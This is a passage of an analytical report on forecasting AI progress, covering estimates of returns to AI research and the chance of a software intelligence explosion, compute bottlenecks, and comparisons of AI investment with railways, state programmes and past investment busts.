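The dispute over paradigm shifts is also unsettled. Alexander finds that progress since 2020 has been smooth, with no shift as large as the one Yudkowsky expected. Since 2024, however, developers have improved models by letting them use more compute while answering a question, known as test-time compute. Critics see this as the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind. They point out that GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the one before.

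Others reply that test-time compute gave a one-off gain worth about two years of progress, and that it soon becomes more expensive than hiring people. Either way, test-time compute weakens the link between training compute and ability that Cotra's model depends on, because two systems with the same training compute can now perform very differently depending on how long each works on an answer.

Yudkowsky also argued that AI would arrive before 2050 because either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better. Alexander thinks events have supported this argument. Its direction looks right so far, but Yudkowsky gave no compute requirement or growth rate to compare with the data, so we can't tell how accurate his reasoning was.

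If transformative AI arrived, we would know the date but would still have to estimate how much compute it required in Cotra's terms. Her figures assume the algorithms of 2020, so checking them will require converting the FLOP of a later training run into the FLOP those algorithms would have needed. For a system trained in 2030, that means multiplying by about 30,000 if algorithms improved 2.8-fold a year, or by about a million if they improved fourfold a year. The same training run could therefore fall above or below an anchor, depending on the assumed rate.

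## Other research fields as guides to the returns on AI research

Forecasters need a rate of algorithmic progress to convert compute used with one year's algorithms into the equivalent amount with another year's. That rate could change if AI systems take over the research behind it, because better AI would then do more research, which would produce better AI. Whether this loop speeds up progress or fades out depends on r, the returns to research. Forecasters have taken estimates of r from fields as different as computer chess and the American economy.

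### Why r = 1 is the threshold

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, explains the loop with an example in which AI systems write papers. One system, running on a fixed stock of chips, writes a paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same chips can run two systems. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months, and if the third takes 18, four systems need four and a half months, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two systems finish it in a month and a half. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as many papers as the last.

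Economists write the same idea as an equation. Leaving out a constant,

growth rate of S = R^λ × S^(−β)

Here S is software efficiency and R is the research effort at the time. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress (at λ = 0.5, doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers). The exponent β measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better, and r = λ/β.

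If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling the software's efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so R is proportional to S. Replacing R with S gives

growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ − β) = S^(λ(1 − 1/r))

The exponent is positive when r is above 1, so growth speeds up, and negative when r is below 1, so growth slows down. With λ = 0.5 and r = 1.4, the exponent is about 0.14, and ten doublings of S make growth about 2.7 times faster. With r = 0.8, the exponent is −0.125, and ten doublings cut growth to about 0.4 of its original rate. An error in r of less than a factor of two, which would hardly matter for a biological anchor, can change the forecast from accelerating growth to slowing growth.

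The equation also gives a quick way to estimate r from human research. If software (S) and research effort (R) both grow at steady rates, λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of S. So r is the growth rate of the output divided by the growth rate of the input.

### The fields behind the estimates

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with its results in the whole American economy and in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. They found that steady improvement required more and more research. For the whole economy, they measured results by total factor productivity, which is how much the economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on intellectual property by the earnings of college-educated men. Their central estimate of r was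 about 0.32, so doubling research raises productivity by about 25%.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted a fuller statistical model to the same data and got about 0.25. They also found surprisingly little evidence that research had affected productivity. The two series rose together so steadily that 67 years of data were only as useful as about three independent observations for telling λ and β apart. The data couldn't rule out λ = 0 (p = 0.13), in which case productivity would have grown just as fast with any number of researchers. Most people would reject that on other grounds, but then the estimate of r depends on those grounds as well as on the data.

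They then estimated r for five kinds of software:

| Field | Measure of research | r from growth rates alone | r from full model | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | Spending divided by wages | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.16–0.34 |
| Computer chess (Stockfish) | Tests of proposed changes | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.58–1.07 |
| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.25–3.1 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.45 | 1.4 | 0.82–2.4 |
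| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.46–3.7 |
| Logic (SAT) solvers | Authors of papers | 4.2 | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 |

(The first two intervals are approximations from the reported standard errors, and the first assumes that λ is positive.)

The chess data are the best of these, with 255 measurements of Stockfish's efficiency between 2013 and 2024 and a daily count of tests. Progress was faster when developers tested more (p = 0.004), although they may also have tested more when the program seemed promising. The shortcut fails badly for chess. Efficiency grew by 55% a year and testing by 23%, so dividing the two gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value of 0.83. At the fitted value, a 23% yearly rise in testing could sustain only about 19% yearly growth in efficiency in the long run. The full model therefore treats most of Stockfish's past growth as temporary,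 while the shortcut assumes it would continue.

Erdil and colleagues had only one average growth rate for each of the other four fields. They started from a wide prior for r, with a 90% range from about 0.03 to 37, and updated it on that rate. One average can't show whether progress was slowing, so these estimates depend heavily on the form of the model and the prior.

The data on SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, are especially thin. An earlier study had concluded that better algorithms contributed at least as much as better hardware, so Erdil and colleagues gave the algorithms the two-year doubling time of Moore's law. SAT solvers are the only field whose interval lies entirely above 1. (Even so, Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, which summarises the study, describes none of the software estimates as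 significantly above 1.)

The units differ too. The threshold of 1 applies to how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can run, whereas the computer vision figure measures the compute needed for training and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much experience a program needs to learn a game. Epoch AI puts more weight on chess, which has the best data and an estimate slightly below 1.

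None of these estimates covers language models, the software that forecasters most want to know about. Forethought reports that preliminary internal analysis at Epoch AI suggested r was at least as high for language models as for computer vision, but nobody else can assess that without published data. Davidson earlier estimated an even higher r, about 7, for computer hardware. Values of r therefore range from 0.25 to 7 across these fields, and a forecaster who treated them all as one reference class could defend almost any expectation about AI.

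### Counting the research

Much of this spread may come from how people count research. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but the research behind it covered electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they didn't know how to add it all up. They published the cases in which they were most confident. This was sensible, but it means that the fields available for comparison are those whose research can be counted, and these may not be the ones that most resemble AI.

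For a new field, the estimate of r depends heavily on how broadly researchers are counted. A broad count for chess might include everyone working on game-playing programs, while a narrow one would include only the developers of the best engines. The narrow count usually grows faster because it starts from a smaller base, and faster growth in the input means a lower r. Spending is also an awkward measure, because a surge can raise salaries or bring in less productive researchers without increasing research in proportion.

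Language models show how far this can move the estimate. Suppose the compute needed for a given performance falls to a third each year. The shortcut then gives these values of r:

| What counts as research input | Yearly growth | r |
|---|---|---|
| All AI research, by Davidson's count of papers | 1.11-fold | 10.5 |
| Staff at leading AI companies, low estimate | 2-fold | 1.6 |
| Staff at leading AI companies, high estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 |
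| AI chips | 3.3-fold | 0.9 |

The growth rates for staff and chips come from existing estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). The rates cover different periods, and nobody would measure research by the number of chips alone. Still, the choice between the low and high staff estimates alone determines whether r is clearly above 1 or right at that threshold.

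Uncertainty about the output has a similar effect. Cunningham and colleagues list published estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold a year when improvements after the main training run are included. With research input growing threefold a year, these estimates give values of r from about 0.4 to 2.1.

### From computer vision to a range for AI

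In its first report, Forethought put r for AI software at roughly 1 to 4, and at 0.5 to 2 if the stock of compute stayed fixed. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) then narrowed this to a median by starting from the computer vision estimate and adjusting it five times:

| Adjustment | Multiplier | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision estimate | | 1.4 |
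| Efficient training also produces more capable AI | 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements after the main training run | 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 0.75 | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger computers to explore | 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Software moves closer to its limits by 2030 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment converts gains in training efficiency, which let a developer train a more capable model, into equally useful increases in the number of copies of the old model. Small machine-learning experiments suggested that a twofold gain in efficiency was worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of copies, studies of human productivity suggested 2.5, and Forethought chose 2.

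The factor of 9/16 compares two measurements of progress in image recognition. Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every 9 months. OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months, but it held performance fixed, which excluded algorithms that help only at a larger scale. For the last adjustment, Forethought assumed that software was about ten orders of magnitude from its limits, that r would fall linearly to zero as software approached them, and that software would improve by three orders of magnitude by 2030.

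The two upward adjustments multiply r by 2.9 and the three downward ones divide it by about 3.4, so r stays close to its starting value. As with the biological anchors, the errors may not cancel. If Forethought had used 1.7 for the first adjustment, the median would have been 1.0, and with 2.5 it would have been 1.5.

Forethought set the range at a factor of three either side of its median of 1.2, from 0.4 to 3.6, with every value equally likely on a logarithmic scale. About 58% of that range lies above 1, hence its estimate of a roughly 60% chance of acceleration. The share above 1 would have been 50% with a median of 1.0 and 68% with a median of 1.5.

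Even with r above 1, acceleration can be gradual. In Forethought's model, each doubling of software takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p is the effect of extra research labour on the pace when compute is fixed. At the median values of r = 1.2 and p = 0.3, each doubling takes only about 3% less time than the last. Much of the speed in Forethought's scenarios comes from an initial jump when AI first automates the research. Forethought estimated this jump at a factor of 2 to 32, mostly from surveys of researchers and simple models. Overall, it estimated a 60% chance of more than three years of AI progress in one year, and a 20% chance of more than ten.

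### Researchers who also had more compute

The borrowed estimates mostly compare software progress with the number of people working on it, but those people also had faster computers every year. Suppose (with invented figures) that software efficiency triples each year while the number of researchers doubles and compute for experiments quadruples. Counting only researchers gives r = ln 3 / ln 2, or about 1.6. If researchers and compute matter equally, research input grows by √(2 × 4), or 2.8-fold a year, and r is about 1.06. If compute then stops growing, only the researchers' half of the input responds to better software, so the value that determines whether progress accelerates is half of r, or 0.53.

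Forethought also gives researchers and compute equal weight in its growth model, but its adjustment for fixed compute lowers r by only a quarter. If compute for experiments had grown as fast as the number of researchers, the same model would imply cutting r by half. The median would then be 0.8 and the chance of acceleration about 40%. Forethought justifies the smaller cut by arguing that the most useful experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the supply of compute, so developers can't run more of these experiments. This argument about how AI research works is plausible, but the data on computer vision can't confirm it.

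Epoch AI was more cautious, concluding that a software-only acceleration was possible but that the data were not strong evidence for one. Hardware and software have improved at similar rates, perhaps because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas.

### Borrowing from factories

How much fixed compute would hold research back depends on how easily researchers can replace experiments with thought. Because nobody has a good measurement of this for AI, some forecasters have borrowed the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital from the wider economy. This is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. The usual model is

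output = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where K is capital, L is labour, a is the weight on capital, and the elasticity is 1/(1 − ρ). For AI research, K becomes compute, L becomes the thinking that people or AI systems do, and the output becomes the pace of software progress. If the elasticity is below 1, ρ is negative, and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. When K and L both start at 1, even unlimited labour can't raise the pace above a^(1/ρ) times its starting value. With equal weights, the limits are:

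| Elasticity | ρ | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | −1.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 |
| 0.87 | −0.15 | 100 |
| 1 | 0 | no limit |

Researchers at Epoch AI used an elasticity estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing and concluded that a software-only acceleration would end before efficiency had improved even tenfold. Forethought's reply, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), reports second-hand that economic estimates range from 0.45 to 0.87. Across that range, the maximum speed-up varies from about 2 to 100, so these estimates would not settle the question even if they applied perfectly to AI. The maximum also depends on a, the weight on compute. At an elasticity of 0.71, lowering a from 0.7 to 0.3 raises the maximum speed-up from about 2.4 to 20.

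Forethought's most convincing objection to using these figures is that economists typically estimate the elasticity from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while automated research could raise that ratio by several orders of magnitude. The data also show the effect of adding workers, but not of making them smarter or faster. Most estimates describe the short run. Over longer periods, firms find ways to use abundant labour, and the elasticity seems to move closer to 1. Forethought argues that AI systems could reorganise research in this way within days or weeks.

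It also notes that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments, whereas hiring more people at a washing-machine factory doesn't give it more machines. A sceptic can object that only experiments close to the size of the largest models count. Forethought responds that the number of these the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed.

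These objections make the manufacturing figure weak evidence, but they don't provide a better figure. Forethought prefers a range for ρ of −0.2 to 0, largely because it judges a maximum speed-up below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. It based that judgment on conversations with AI researchers and a list of what abundant AI labour could do. If nobody knows how the model behaves outside the observed range, values of ρ close to zero are uncertain too. Forethought allows for this by giving only a 10–40% chance that software alone could raise effective compute by five orders of magnitude within a year.

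A direct measurement would be better than either source. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity for AI companies from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the results were inconclusive. They propose an experiment in which companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to research teams. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

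### Too many researchers at once

The equation for r also assumes that each doubling of research effort speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many researchers are already at work. This assumption becomes a serious weakness only when the number of researchers grows enormously. At λ = 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times faster. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that this relationship can't hold at every scale. A factory could hire any number of today's engineers and still not double its productivity in ten minutes, because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it before starting on the next.

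Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, therefore adds the technology for dividing and coordinating research to the model. Progress is limited by whichever is scarcer, researchers or this coordination technology. If coordination technology improves at least as fast as the supply of researchers grows, the usual result holds. If it improves more slowly than that but faster than the technology being researched, progress still accelerates, but later. If it improves more slowly than the technology being researched, automation might raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. An r above 1 therefore no longer guarantees acceleration on fixed inputs, though an r below 1 still rules it out.

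This is a problem for every estimate borrowed from human research, because the number of human researchers has never grown fast enough to test the limit. AI agents may be easier to coordinate than human researchers, since copies can share code and results without years of training. But copies of one model tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents start to duplicate each other's work.

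### Feedback in 2026

The borrowed values of r describe what would happen once AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimated how strong the loop was in September 2026, when AI did only part of it. They measured capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one scale. Progress sustains its own acceleration if the product of three quantities exceeds 1:

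returns to research × gain in research productivity per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress

For the first, they divided a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency by threefold growth in research effort, which gives 1. For the third, past data on compute and capability suggested 6.5 (in natural logarithms). The second therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15% per point. They estimated from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the second had been about 9% since the launch of coding agents.

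With these figures, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. At 9% a point, that slightly less than doubles research productivity, which would have to triple for the loop to sustain an acceleration on its own. The product of the three quantities is about 0.6, so the loop was adding to progress but needed growth in other inputs to sustain an acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough, and it depends on the same ratio of growth rates that proved misleading for chess. If the returns to research were 1.7 instead of 1, a 9% gain per point would be enough. Using the tenfold estimate of yearly algorithmic progress would raise the estimated returns to about 2.1. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much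 faster than threefold a year, which would lower the estimate.

The gain per point also seems to be rising, so the loop could become self-sustaining later. Even then, the acceleration might be brief. If training depends on two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one, unlimited progress on that process would at most double overall efficiency.

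## Past investment booms and state programmes as guides to AI spending

If AI research needs growing inputs to keep accelerating, its pace depends partly on how long companies can go on raising their spending on chips and data centres. Nobody can observe that limit, so forecasters express AI spending as a share of gross domestic product (GDP) and compare it with the shares that railways, telecoms networks or the Apollo programme took.

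### AI's share of GDP

Epoch AI's measure of American AI investment combines above-trend computer purchases with data-centre construction and networking equipment. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, puts the AI build-out at about 0.8% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026. All computing infrastructure together came to about 1.5%, up from an average of 0.7% in 2015–2022. (The 1.4% that Epoch AI has also published for that quarter refers to this wider total.)

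The networking estimate depends on several steps of inference. Epoch AI divides the data-centre revenue of Arista, which makes network switches, by Arista's 19% share of the world market to get a market of about $36 billion a year. It assigns 70% of that to the United States, roughly in line with where the big cloud companies spend, and then adds spending on a type of switch that Nvidia sells. But 70% of $36 billion is only about 0.08% of US GDP, so even a large error in the networking estimate would hardly change the total.

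The trend in computer purchases matters much more. The method counts purchases above the old trend as AI, so the estimate would be too low if businesses had cut their ordinary purchases, and too high if they had bought more office computers than the trend implied. Soto and colleagues warn that such baselines may become less reliable over time, as other changes affect purchases. So far the excess does look like AI spending, because since mid-2023 it has closely followed net imports of AI chips and Nvidia's sales to American customers.

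Price changes also bias the estimate, because the shares are not adjusted for inflation. Computer prices fell for decades, but The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* reports that they rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026. A company that pays more for the same servers raises AI's share of GDP without adding any compute. The estimate also leaves out data centres that American companies build abroad. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that investment in information processing equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% that quarter, so the share has probably grown since the first quarter.

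Most other published shares are higher, largely because they count different things. Bloomberg Opinion's *The AI Spending Boom Is Massive But Not Unprecedented* (2025) reports two estimates for 2025: 1.2% from the analyst Paul Kedrosky, and 1.3% from Jens Nordvig, who worked from Nvidia's revenue. Asianet Newsable's *Apollo's Torsten Slok Says AI Capex Is Growing Nearly Twice As Fast* reports an estimate of 1.4% for the same year from Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. His figure covers all capital spending by the biggest cloud companies, whether or not it is for AI. *AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs, 2026) reports a forecast of 2% for 2026 from the research firm TS Lombard.

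Kedrosky also gives a figure of about 2%, which includes more than spending. According to Wccftech, he inferred $312 billion of AI investment from Nvidia's sales, then doubled it to allow for the effects on the rest of the economy.

The highest figures are projections. In March, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, took the $8.2 billion cost of a 200-megawatt data-centre campus and scaled it up to the 200 gigawatts of capacity that developers had announced or planned. The total was $8.2 trillion, or 2.8% of GDP a year over 2025–2032. By September Van Nieuwerburgh had raised the average to 3.63%, partly by counting money that developers will spend before 2033 on projects they finish later. An October revision lowered it to 3.2%, or about $9 trillion in total, according to The Indian Express' *AI’s trillion-dollar bet*.

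If AI spending equals about 1.4% of GDP in 2025 and 2.5% in 2026 (roughly the worldwide capital spending of the five biggest spenders), it would have to average about 3.6% a year from 2027 to 2032 for the average over all eight years to reach 3.2%. People compare this projection with railway figures, which describe track that companies actually laid.

### What earlier booms and programmes cost

For state programmes, Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, give the shares at their peaks. The table combines these with Van Nieuwerburgh's averages and Slok's figure for housing:

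| Boom or programme | Period | Share of US GDP | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways | 1870–1890 | 2.2% | Yearly average |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1% | Yearly average |
| Manhattan Project | Peak year | 0.4% | Single year |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.1% | Yearly average |
| NASA during Apollo | Peak year | 0.8% | Single year |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8% | Yearly average |
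| All information equipment and software | End of 2000 | 4.6% | Single quarter |
| Housing | 2005 | 6.6% | Peak |

Even the scholarly figures are unsettled. Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of the highway average over the same years fell from 1.6% in March to 1.1% in September, and his figure for telecoms rose from 0.8% to a bit more than 1%, according to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*. People who repeat the figures can also present averages as peaks. IBTimes UK's *US Economy 'Would Be in a Recession' Without AI Data Centres* described his 2.8% for AI as larger than the railway boom at its peak, although the 2.4% he gave for railways at the time was an average over 25 years.

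Most of the 6.6% for housing was not part of a boom, because Americans build houses every year. Slok puts the rise in housing investment at 2.2 percentage points of GDP, the rise in telecoms at 0.4 points, and the expected rise in the cloud companies' spending between 2023 and 2027 at 2.5 points. As a share of GDP, housing investment was more than twice as large as AI spending is likely to be in 2027, but the expected rise in AI spending is slightly larger. Epoch AI's 0.8% is mostly an excess over a trend, so it is fairer to compare it with housing's 2.2-point rise than with the 6.6%.

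### Checking a popular table

A table by the investor Tunguz ranks AI sixth among the largest projects in American history. It puts the Second World War at 37.8% of GDP, railways at 6.0%, highways at 2.0%, AI at 1.6%, the telecoms bubble at 1.2%, the Manhattan Project at 0.9% and Apollo at 0.7%. He says each figure is spending in the peak year divided by that year's GDP.

Several rows don't fit that description. The Manhattan Project's share is more than twice Berg and Ho's 0.4%. Tunguz lists its cost as $36 billion in 2025 dollars, which is $2 billion in wartime dollars using his 1944 conversion factor of about 18. That is roughly what the whole project cost, so he seems to have divided several years' spending by one year's GDP. For the war, he gives spending of $63 billion and a GDP of $175 billion, which is 36%, not 37.8%. The Manhattan Project row implies a GDP of about $220 billion only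 a year later.

The AI row has the weakest support. Tunguz gives $500 billion for 2024 without showing how he got it, and the spending he lists for three companies adds up to only $303 billion. That lower total would be 1.0% of the GDP he uses, which would put AI below the telecoms bubble. His projection of 2.8% for 2030 assumes that OpenAI will account for 30% of the market and that GDP will grow by 2.5% a year. If GDP instead grew by 5% a year in nominal terms, as Van Nieuwerburgh assumes, the same spending would be 2.4% of GDP.

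The Apollo row seems reasonably accurate, since it is close to Berg and Ho's 0.8%, although both figures cover all of NASA rather than Apollo alone. The table is still a poor basis for a ceiling on AI spending because it mixes wars, relief programmes and private investment, and the cost of the Second World War doesn't indicate how much shareholders will pay for chips.

### AI and the railways, compared six ways

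Choices like these can reverse a ranking even when every number is right. Here is AI against the American railways, using Van Nieuwerburgh's October average for AI and his September average for railways:

| Measure | AI | Railways | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly average over the build-out | 3.2% (projected) | 2.2% | AI |
| Highest single year so far | 2.5% | 6.0% | Railways |
| AI alone, inside the United States | 0.8% | 2.2% | Railways |
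| Total over the build-out, in percent of one year's GDP | 26% | 45% | Railways |
| Yearly average without imported computers | 1.1% | 2.2% | Railways |
| Value left at the end, in percent of one year's GDP | 12% | 34% | Railways |

The single-year figure for AI is the worldwide capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, including their non-AI spending. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) gives $416 billion for 2025 and a forecast of $801 billion for 2026, when US GDP is about $32 trillion. The 6.0% for railways is from Tunguz's table, so it deserves some suspicion, but Kedrosky uses the same figure. The AI percentage also depends on which regions' spending and GDP are compared. TS Lombard expects worldwide AI spending of $800 billion in 2026, more than 80% of it in the United States. US spending would then be about 2% of US GDP, while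 the worldwide total would be 2.5% of US GDP and well under 1% of world GDP.

The totals are the yearly averages multiplied by eight years for AI and twenty for railways. AI spending averages a larger share of the economy's output per year, but the railway boom lasted so much longer that its total is larger.

Imports matter because GDP measures what a country produces. Statisticians count an imported server as investment and then subtract it as an import, so buying it leaves GDP unchanged. Computing hardware is about two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus, and Apricitas (2026) reports that the vast majority of the computers come from abroad. If all of them did, only a third of the 3.2% would be spending on American output. The railways bought some of their rails from Britain, so their figure needs the same adjustment. Imports are also why claims about AI's share of economic growth vary so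 much. Van Nieuwerburgh wrote that AI investment accounted for essentially all growth at the end of 2025, while Apricitas found that, after subtracting imports, it contributed only 0.3 percentage points of the 4.4% growth rate a quarter earlier.

The last row assumes that chips lose their value evenly over four years, and buildings, power lines and railways over forty. After eight years of steady spending on chips, the owners hold chips worth only about two years of that spending, because they have already replaced the early ones. Eight years of steady spending on buildings leaves about 90% of the amount spent, and twenty years of steady spending on railways leaves about fifteen years' worth. These lifetimes are rough, and the calculation ignores economic growth, but only an extreme change to the assumption about railways would reverse the result.

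Yearly spending, including imports, is the relevant figure for judging whether AI is straining the supply of capital, since companies have to pay for imports too. The last row is more useful for estimating how much the boom will leave behind.

### Two forecasts built on state programmes

Cotra's model of AI timelines needs a limit on what a developer would pay for one training run. She assumed that the largest run would cost about $1 billion in 2025 and that the cost would then double every two years until it levelled off at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. She chose this limit with projects such as the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme in mind. On that schedule, spending would reach the limit in the early 2040s.

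In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander judged that Cotra and Davidson had been "pretty close" on companies' willingness to spend. His comparison covers the growth in spending since 2020, so it doesn't test the 1% limit, which nobody expected a developer to approach so soon, or the slower growth that Cotra expected after 2025.

Berg and Ho asked what would happen if the American government pooled the country's AI resources and spent as much on them, relative to GDP, as it once did on these programmes. They weren't predicting such a project. Their calculation has four steps:

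1. **Convert the shares into money.** The Manhattan Project's 0.4% of GDP would be about $122 billion a year today, and NASA's 0.8% would be $244 billion.
2. **Buy hardware for three years.** At NASA's share, with 80% of the money going to hardware, the project spends about $586 billion on chips.
3. **Convert money into speed.** A dollar buys 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second in the first year and 30% more in each year after that. Together, the chips can perform about 1.7 × 10²² FLOP per second.
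4. **Train for 100 days.** The chips run at 40% of their maximum speed, and arithmetic at lower precision doubles that speed. The run uses about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

GPT-4 used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so this run would be about 5,700 times as large, while Berg and Ho report 10,000 times. They based their headline figure on 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is between this result and the 3 × 10²⁹ they got by extending the trend in Nvidia's sales. The sales trend gave them the equivalent of 27 million H100 chips, which would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 100 days under the assumptions in step 4, so the headline figure is reasonable for that method. At the Manhattan Project's own share of GDP, the run would be less than 3,000 times as large as GPT-4's.

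Berg and Ho also checked whether there would be enough electricity. They estimated that the chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, less than the 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity that companies planned to install in 2027. Their estimate may be too low. At the power draw of existing H100 servers, 27 million chips would need about 38 gigawatts, so the estimate depends heavily on how much more efficient new chips are and on how Berg and Ho allowed for chips running below full speed. Van Nieuwerburgh's cost of $41 billion per gigawatt also suggests a higher figure, since three years of spending at NASA's share would pay for about 18 gigawatts of data centres. If the chips need closer to that much, a lack of power could delay the run.

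They also acknowledged other obstacles. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, buying on such a scale would raise prices, and developers need time for trial runs before attempting a run that large.

Cotra's 1% is the cost of the computing that one run uses, while Berg and Ho's 0.8% is yearly spending on hardware, which would outlast the run. If the chips last four years, a 100-day run uses up about 7% of their life, or $40 billion of the $586 billion. That is about 0.13% of GDP, far below Cotra's limit. On her schedule, no developer would spend that much on a run until about 2035, whereas Berg and Ho's project would do it by the end of 2027. A 100-day run that cost 1% of GDP would need chips worth more than $4 trillion.

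Private companies have since shown that AI spending can reach NASA's share of GDP without a national project. By Epoch AI's narrow measure, AI investment inside the United States had already reached 0.8% of GDP at the start of 2026. Berg and Ho had anticipated this, because extrapolating Nvidia's sales gave them about as much money as the Apollo comparison did. The state would mainly add the ability to pool compute. They estimated that putting the country's chips under one organisation would give the largest project four or five times as much compute.

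### From a boom to a bust

People also use past booms to argue that the AI boom will end in a crash. Highways, Apollo and the Manhattan Project reveal little about this, because the government paid for them and no investors expected a return. The obvious private cases are railways, telecoms and housing, which all ended in crashes. Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption* lists panics in 1873, 1893 and 1896 that followed overinvestment in railways, but because they all involve the same industry, they are closer to one case than to three.

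If three out of three past booms ended in a bust, the next has an 88% chance of doing so, with a 95% interval from about 46% to almost 100%, using the same prior that Freitas-Groff used for inventions. Adding a single case can change this estimate considerably. Electrification between 1905 and 1925 didn't end in a comparable crash, but many companies that owned electric utilities failed in the Depression a few years later. Counting it as a boom without a bust lowers the estimate to 70%, and counting it as a bust raises it to 90%. The sample also overrepresents busts, the opposite of the bias in Wikipedia's list of inventions, because people remember investment booms largely for ending in disaster.

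Busts also differ greatly in how much damage they do. Slok notes that the telecoms bust contributed to the mildest American recession since the Second World War, whereas the fall in housing investment, from 6.2% of GDP in early 2006 to 3% at the end of 2008, made the financial crisis much worse. He warns that a boom that builds at 0.85 percentage points of GDP a year can unwind at a similar pace. Judging by his housing figures, it could unwind faster, since housing investment rose by about 0.5 points a year at its quickest and then fell by more than one point a year.

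The damage from a bust depends heavily on who has lent the money. In 2020 the five big spenders used 38% of their operating cash flow for capital spending. The Irish Times reports that this share reached 69% in 2025 and that the companies' own forecasts imply 113% in 2026, a shortfall of $93 billion. Liberty Street Economics' *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (2026) reports that the largest technology companies had already spent more than they earned from operations in the third quarter of 2025. Alphabet and Microsoft can still cover their spending from cash flow, but Oracle plans to spend more than twice its cash flow.

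Van Nieuwerburgh cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that outside investors will provide more than half of the $2.9 trillion the big cloud companies need for extra computing in 2025–2028. About 60% of the whole sum is equity and 40% is debt, but this split understates the borrowing on buildings and power, where lenders may provide 70–80% of the cost. Most of the debt goes there, while the cloud companies put much of their own money into chips. Private lenders publish little about these loans, so it is hard to find out who would bear the losses.

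Economists who have looked at the financing differ mostly in emphasis. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, January 2026) called the risks to financial stability moderate, as long as AI companies meet high earnings expectations. In September, Van Nieuwerburgh saw "meaningful downside risk" but didn't think distress was imminent. He estimated that the industry would need revenue of about $3.7 trillion a year by 2032 to earn the return investors expect, while OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of around $100 billion. Revenue would have to grow by roughly 80% a year. This growth rate is a more useful test than a comparison with railways, because anyone can check each year whether revenue is keeping up.

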